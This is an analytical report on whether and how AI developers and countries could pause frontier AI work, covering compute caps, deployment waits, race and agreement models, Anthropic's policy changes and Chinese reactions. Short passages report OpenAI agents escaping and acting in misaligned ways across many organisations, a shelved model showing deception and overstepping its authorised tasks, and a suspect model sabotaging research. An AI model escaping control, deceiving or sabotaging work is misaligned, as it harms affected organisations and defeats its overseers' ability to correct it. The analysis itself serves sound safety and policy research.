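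The square-root rule gives a similar result. Capping research compute at 15 percent of the total, down from 64 percent, would reduce research speed to about 48 percent of its original level. In Gan's model, this would delay an 18-month takeoff by nine months. A full year's delay would require a cap of about 10 percent. If the company applied the 15 percent cap for only three months, it would finish at most about 1.4 months late.

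A cap on research compute slows research as soon as it begins, while a rule against using new models has more effect later. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, slightly prefer the cap but would ideally combine the two. For a developer with one suspect model, the choice also depends on the kind of danger. Giving the model fewer chips would slow its work, but it could still sabotage the remaining research. Withdrawing it would prevent this, even if the rest of the lab continued at nearly full speed.

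| Measure | Estimated delay | What it delays | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting one pretraining run six weeks late | 2 to 3 days | Dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| Waiting 14 days before using each new model in research | 37 days | Superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| Waiting 60 days before using each new model in research | 126 days | Superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| Capping capability research at 15 percent of compute | About a year | Intelligence explosion | Larsen and Dean |

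Lifland thinks the first figure is slightly too low. All four estimates come from the AI Futures Project or its model, so their broad agreement is not independent confirmation.

### OpenAI's setbacks in 2026

OpenAI's recent experience is the nearest thing to a test of how far a temporary partial shutdown sets a company back. It had to pause some of its work after its agents escaped over the summer. Parrack reports that the company has notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity by its agents.

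OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Safety chief Saachi Jain said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). *The Wall Street Journal* reported that it showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

By November 19, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, at most about seven weeks after it had planned to release GPT-6.1. Zvi Mowshowitz (*AI #195*, 2026) reported that it matched Anthropic's Fable on Epoch AI's index and was three points behind Fable on Artificial Analysis's. Two weeks later, Mowshowitz (*AI #197*, 2026) judged it intelligent but in many ways less useful than its predecessors, and was still mostly using Claude Opus 5.5.

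OpenAI paused some of its work, cancelled a release and was still level with the leader on one major index by mid-November. This is evidence against the idea that losing a few weeks puts a company out of the race. But OpenAI might have been ahead without these setbacks, and research lost in September might not affect its models until 2027.

The seven weeks are also a poor measure of lost research time. OpenAI may have been developing GPT-6.2 before it shelved GPT-6.1, in which case cancelling the release would have delayed research only slightly. A pause in training could set research back further without delaying any public release. Parrack's estimate of weeks to months is probably as precise as an outsider can make.

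### Whether careful pacing pays for itself

Parrack suggests that pacing might cost the United States no time, because a steadier lab would avoid setbacks like these. *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) similarly argues that slower AI development is smoother and therefore faster.

Whether this works depends on how much the lab slows down and how many setbacks it avoids. Suppose a lab at full speed loses two months a year to accidents and failed models, so it makes ten months of progress. A careful lab that avoids every setback can make the same progress at 83 percent of full speed, which takes only 69 percent of the research compute by the square-root rule. If being careful prevents only half of the lost time, the lab has to work at 91 percent of full speed, which takes 83 percent of the compute.

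Modest pacing could therefore save more time than it loses if setbacks regularly delay labs by months, but severe pacing almost certainly could not. At the 48 percent speed that follows from Larsen and Dean's cap, a lab would need to avoid more than six months of setbacks a year to make up for the slowdown. Anthropic's 14-day wait is much more likely to make up for the time it takes. If Gould and Bostock are right about the total delay it would cause, it would have to prevent only a little over five weeks of lost time during the whole takeoff.

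A slower pace also has to prevent the setbacks. A lab that ran fewer experiments but left its test environments insecure could still have agents escape. Waiting periods are more likely to help, because they give staff time to test a model before it works on anything important. Even then, a two-week test may miss behaviour that appears only when many copies of a model work together for a long time. GPT-6.1 failed its alignment tests, so a lack of testing was not OpenAI's problem with that model.

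If OpenAI's rivals run at full speed and avoid serious accidents, OpenAI falls behind them whether it loses time to setbacks or to pacing itself. Parrack's evidence comes mainly from one company over a few months, which is too little to tell how often a fast-moving lab has to stop.

Timing is a stronger argument for caution, because in Gan's model an early stop delays the lab less than half as much as a late one. An early stop would save time on average if it had at least a 44 percent chance of preventing an equally long one at month 15. A partial stop would need a smaller chance, as long as researchers still had what they needed to find the fault. But if the early model didn't yet have the fault that would later force the lab to stop, the lab would lose time to both stops.

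## Why leaders and laggards weigh the same pause differently

A three-month pause costs a developer more when a rival is right behind it than when the nearest rival is half a year away. An invented example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose two developers are racing, and each one's chance of finishing first is

1 / (1 + e^(−lead/s))

The lead is measured in months and is negative for a developer that is behind. The number s, also in months, sets how much luck matters. The developer that is ahead nearly always wins when s is small, but the race gets closer to a coin toss as s grows. The table uses s = 4 and assumes that one developer pauses for three months while the other carries on.

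| Position before the pause | Chance of finishing first without the pause | Chance with the pause |
|---|---|---|
| Leader, six months ahead | 82 percent | 68 percent |
| Near equal | 50 percent | 32 percent |
| Laggard, six months behind | 18 percent | 10 percent |

The near equal loses the most, about 18 percentage points, compared with 14 for the leader and fewer than 9 for the laggard. But the laggard loses almost half of its original chance, while the leader loses only a sixth.

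These shares affect whether a pause is worth it. Suppose a developer cares only about finishing first with a safe AI, and its AI has a 50 percent chance of being safe without a pause. The leader should pause if the extra safety work would raise that chance to at least 60 percent. The near equal would need 78 percent and the laggard 96 percent. The same safety work can therefore justify a pause for the leader but not for the others.

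The result also depends heavily on s, which nobody has measured. The next table shows how many percentage points each developer loses by pausing for three months.

| s | Leader | Near equal | Laggard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 4 | 45 | Less than 1 |
| 4 months | 14 | 18 | 9 |
| 13 months | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| 24 months | 3 | 3 | 3 |

People who think a few months are trivial believe, in effect, that s is large. When s is 24 months, the near equal loses only about 3 points. Those who think a few months are decisive believe that s is small, but even then a leader with a comfortable lead loses little by pausing. The 13 months in the third row comes from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, where Gan uses a formula of the same kind for three competing labs. Gan chose the value that would make the labs put half their compute into capability research, so it is not a measurement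 either.

The example also assumes that the pause sets a developer back the full three months. If growing compute reduced the setback to 1.1 months, as in Gan's model of an early stop, the near equal would lose 7 points instead of 18 when s is 4.

### How closeness erodes caution

A developer might not mind losing if it trusted the winner. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) included this possibility in an early model of an AI race. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If it doesn't work, the result is a disaster worth 0 to everyone.

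A team values its own success at 1 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them. If e is 0, a team is as happy with a rival's success as with its own, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader chooses

safety = capability gap ÷ e

up to a maximum of 1. Suppose e is 0.5 and the leader is 0.3 ahead, so it chooses a safety level of 0.6. To draw level, the second team would have to cut its own safety to 0.3, which would give it a 30 percent chance of success. If it lets the leader win, it has a 60 percent chance of an outcome worth 0.5 to it, which is also worth 0.3. The second team gains nothing by cutting corners, and the leader can afford its precautions.

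If the gap shrinks to 0.1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises from 40 to 80 percent. A leader that uses most of its lead for a pause might therefore take more risks afterwards. The pause would have to make its AI safer by enough to outweigh those risks.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams take more risks when they know more about capabilities. With two teams, maximum enmity and capability ranging from 0 to 2, their formulas give no risk of disaster if nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. The risk is 33 percent if each team knows only its own capability and 42 percent if everyone knows every team's. On this view, public charts showing a rival three months behind could make a leader less careful. But each team in the model chooses its safety level once and can't respond when a rival slows down.

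### Laggards who give up and laggards who gamble

In some economic models of patent races, such as those Harris and Vickers developed in the 1980s, a firm that falls far enough behind stops trying. The win-chance example can show why. Suppose first place is worth 100, second place is worth nothing, and staying in the race costs 15. A laggard with an 18 percent chance of winning should stay, but a three-month pause would cut its chance to 10 percent. It should then quit, which would let the leader slow down safely.

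AI developers that are behind have good reasons to continue. A company in second place can still earn a great deal, and followers can copy part of the leader's work. Chinese developers have remained months behind since 2023 without giving up.

A laggard that stays in the race might take more risks to catch up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested this with volunteers recruited online. Participants played in pairs as rival companies, each choosing Safe or Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved a company forward one step, while Unsafe moved it one and a half and gave a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, and tied companies split the prize.

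A winner who had chosen Unsafe could lose all their earnings. The chance was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum that the researchers set at 10, 60 or 90 percent. At 90 percent, someone who won by choosing Unsafe every time had a 10 percent chance of keeping their earnings.

The main analysis covered 2,888 choices by 338 people in 172 pairs. Participants who were behind chose Unsafe more often than those who were ahead. In the fullest statistical model, when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each extra step ahead cut a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. If a tied player chose Unsafe half the time, a player one step ahead would do so about 43 percent of the time, and a player one step behind about 57 percent.

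This is weak evidence. The result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.048), and it was no longer significant when the researchers left out what each player had done in the first round. It also did not hold for players who had just chosen Unsafe. In a simpler model that averaged over these situations, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and the data did not support the two hypotheses they had registered, about the level of risk and people's attitudes to it.

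The opponent's behaviour had a clearer effect. In the fullest model, when a player was level with the opponent and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 80 percent higher if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. A developer that sees a rival cutting corners may therefore be a greater danger than one that is only behind. But each player in the experiment risked only their own earnings, whereas an AI disaster could also harm a careful developer.

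### A leader that waits

The risk of a shared disaster gives rivals a reason to slow down even when each cares only about its own profit. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can each choose any speed from zero to full at any time. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, slower than a firm's AI advances at full speed. Whenever the leading firm's AI is more advanced than safety knowledge can handle, a disaster could end both firms' profits.

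They find an equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies that neither firm would gain by abandoning alone, in which the leader waits. If the leader's AI is too capable to be safe, but not too far beyond that point, the leader stops until safety knowledge or its rival catches up. The follower works at full speed until the firms are level. After that, both advance only as fast as safety knowledge does.

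The follower has no safety reason to slow down, because only the most capable AI adds to the danger. A pause would only reduce its profit. This is a sharper difference between leaders and laggards than the one in the win-chance example, but it doesn't apply to every suspect model, because a follower's AI might escape and cause damage even if the leader has a more capable one. Gan's models allow for this by assigning a separate danger to each developer's AI.

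Whether the leader should wait depends on what it expects the follower to do after catching up. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the leader earns 0.345, measured against its current rate of profit, if it races from the start. If it lets the follower catch up and the follower keeps racing, it earns 0.340. By their equations, it would earn 0.370 if the follower then slowed down too. Waiting could therefore gain the leader 0.025 or lose it 0.005, so it should wait if it sees more than about a one-in-six chance that the follower will slow down.

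Three numbers determine which equilibria exist: α is how fast a firm's profit grows with its own capability, β is how fast that profit falls as the rival improves, and g is the speed of safety progress as a share of full speed. If the danger from racing, expressed as a constant rate of disaster, is below (1 − g) × (α − β), the firms cannot keep pacing together. If it is above (1 − g) × α, universal racing is no longer an equilibrium. In between, both racing and pacing are possible.

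In the example, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, so the limits are 0.5 and 1. The danger is 0.9, between these limits, so the firms could end up either racing or pacing, although both would earn more by pacing once they were level. Faster safety progress lowers both limits and makes pacing easier to sustain.

Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. Suppose a firm can hide a new model for three months and safety improves at half the speed of full-speed development. If the firm cheats, it can build a lead worth a month and a half of full-speed work before its rival notices. At intermediate levels of danger, pacing can survive only if the hiding time is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators inside the companies could shorten that time, and Amodei's plan starts with such evaluators.

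This is the opposite of what Armstrong and colleagues concluded about information. In their model, each team makes a single, final decision, and knowing that a rival is close makes that decision more reckless. Firms here can respond to each other, so knowing that a rival has kept its promise makes it easier for them to keep slowing down.

### Promises to stop first

Some leaders of AI companies say they would accept a pause if everyone else did. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said "I think so" when asked about this at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Amodei agreed that it would be better for the world, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from these remarks and studies firms that cannot restart once they stop.

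If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop before the danger gets far out of hand. If they find out slowly, each would rather confirm that its rival has stopped before stopping itself. When trust is so low that each firm thinks its rival is quite likely to be one that never stops, both race until disaster. When trust is moderate, faster detection can even do harm at first, because each firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop.

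A company that pauses alone may not slow its rivals much. In Gan's model of three labs, takeoff lasts 18 months if they race, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A rule that bound all three would stretch takeoff to 69 months and cut that chance to about 4 percent. If only one lab follows the rule, the others slow down only partly. These results depend on Gan's high starting estimate of the danger, but they explain why a lab might support a common rule yet refuse to follow it alone.

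When Anthropic dropped its own promise to pause, it argued that competitors might not pause too. Under its original policy, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company would stop developing and deploying AI if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. It replaced that policy in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

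Besides competition, Anthropic (2026) cited tests that often could not settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, slow action by governments, and the possibility that a single company could not meet the strictest security requirements. But these problems would be easier to accept if pausing had no drawbacks.

Under the new policy, Anthropic still promises to pause in the case where a pause would hurt it least. If it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as long as necessary to show that it has contained the catastrophic risk. The promise lapses once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic also promises that if every competitor with such a model has strong precautions, it will delay until its own match theirs. This second promise resembles the pacing equilibrium, in which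 each firm's restraint depends on what the other does.

The first promise may rarely apply, because the leading American companies are so close together. A company also judges for itself whether its lead is significant, and it has an incentive to decide that it isn't. Yet Anthropic later postponed a training run by six weeks and adopted its 14-day wait without being obliged to do either. Dropping the commitment made Anthropic's restraint harder for rivals to predict but did not end it. Anthropic revised the policy three more times by the end of May 2026.

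### An agreement that runs out of time

Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* models a leading country and a follower that are deciding whether to pause. Neither government can rely on a court to enforce a promise. The table gives the value of each outcome.

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 2.5 each | Leader 0.6, follower 3.2 |
| Leader advances | Leader 3.2, follower 0.6 | 1.0 each |

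These values combine the chance of catastrophe, the cost of development and the benefit of controlling the technology. Gan assumes a 10 percent chance of catastrophe if both countries pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do.

Without monitoring, the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by advancing whether or not the other pauses. A country that advances gets a payoff of 3.2 instead of 2.5 if its rival pauses, and 1.0 instead of 0.6 if its rival advances. So both advance and get 1.0, although each would get 2.5 if both paused.

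Inspections can remove the incentive to cheat. If a country catches its rival cheating in time, it resumes development, and the rival's payoff is 1.0 instead of 3.2. A 32 percent chance of being caught is enough to make cheating no better than complying. But inspectors have to find the violation before the rival overtakes the paused leader, and a shorter deadline requires more intensive and expensive inspections.

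The deadline gets shorter as the pause continues. Both countries keep adding chips while their AI stays the same, so a secret programme that starts later works faster. In Gan's main example, a follower that starts cheating on the first day needs 12 months to catch up. If it starts after a year, it needs 8.6 months, and if it starts after two years, it needs 5.7. The countries are willing to pay for enough monitoring only while this time is at least 6.9 months, so the agreement is sustainable until month 18.9.

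| Case | Catch-up time at the start | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|---|
| Main example | 12 months | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 12 months | 31.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 12 months | 10.9 |
| Leader expects 60 percent of control if both race, instead of half | 12 months | 2.9 |
| Follower has as much compute as the leader | 4.4 months | Never |

The fourth row shows why a laggard may be a reluctant partner. The more certain it is to lose an open race, the more it can gain by cheating rather than complying. In the last row, the follower is still six months behind but can catch up too quickly for affordable inspections to be effective. Halving the cost of monitoring would make that agreement possible at first.

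Twelve months may be too long for China. Parrack's estimate of Chinese compute implies 7.6 months, and with that figure in the same equations, the agreement could hold for only about two months. The values in the first table are also illustrative. When Gan uses the much higher risks from the takeoff scenario, the threat to restart is not believable at first, and the agreement can hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

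If the countries start level, how long the agreement can last depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive. If six months' worth of full-speed progress is enough, the agreement can never hold at Gan's baseline cost of monitoring, but if it takes twelve months' worth, the agreement can last until month 12.4. Believing that a few months decide the race therefore makes it harder to agree not to race.

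A short pause avoids much of this difficulty. Gan's main example is a 36-month pause. If both countries instead agreed to stop for three months, a follower six months behind with equal compute could cheat from the first day and narrow the gap, but it would not catch up before the leader restarted.

### How the offer looks from China

Chinese commentators mostly took the American talk of slowing down as an attempt to hold China back. Two days after Amodei's September essay, *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that the state-backed *Global Times* had called it a "Cold War playbook". China's foreign ministry also objected, according to *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (The New Indian Express, 2026).

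Amodei had given them grounds for this reading. In the same essay, he asked the United States not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and called for action against smuggling and against Chinese use of data centres abroad (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

The win-chance example shows why a laggard would object to this combination. If both sides paused equally, China's chance of finishing first would stay at 18 percent. If chip controls then widened the American lead from six months to nine, that chance would fall to 10 percent. This is the same result as if China had paused alone for three months, even though the American side had described the pause as mutual.

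Some commentators doubted that American companies would slow down at all. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, reported Chinese experts' view that Americans who wanted to slow down and those who opposed a moratorium both aimed to contain China. In the full article, reprinted in Sputnik's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026), the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua said of the companies, "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) pointed out that the same companies were still adding computing power, building new models and preparing to sell shares.

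Ma's suspicion resembles Gan's prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best if only the other one stops. Anthropic's later delays are some evidence against that suspicion, though six weeks is a small sacrifice for a company that was ahead. State media may take a harder line in public than Chinese negotiators would in private. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun criticised "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" but also called on all parties to develop AI jointly for everyone's benefit. An American offer to pause without new chip controls would test whether China objects to slowing down or only to falling further behind.
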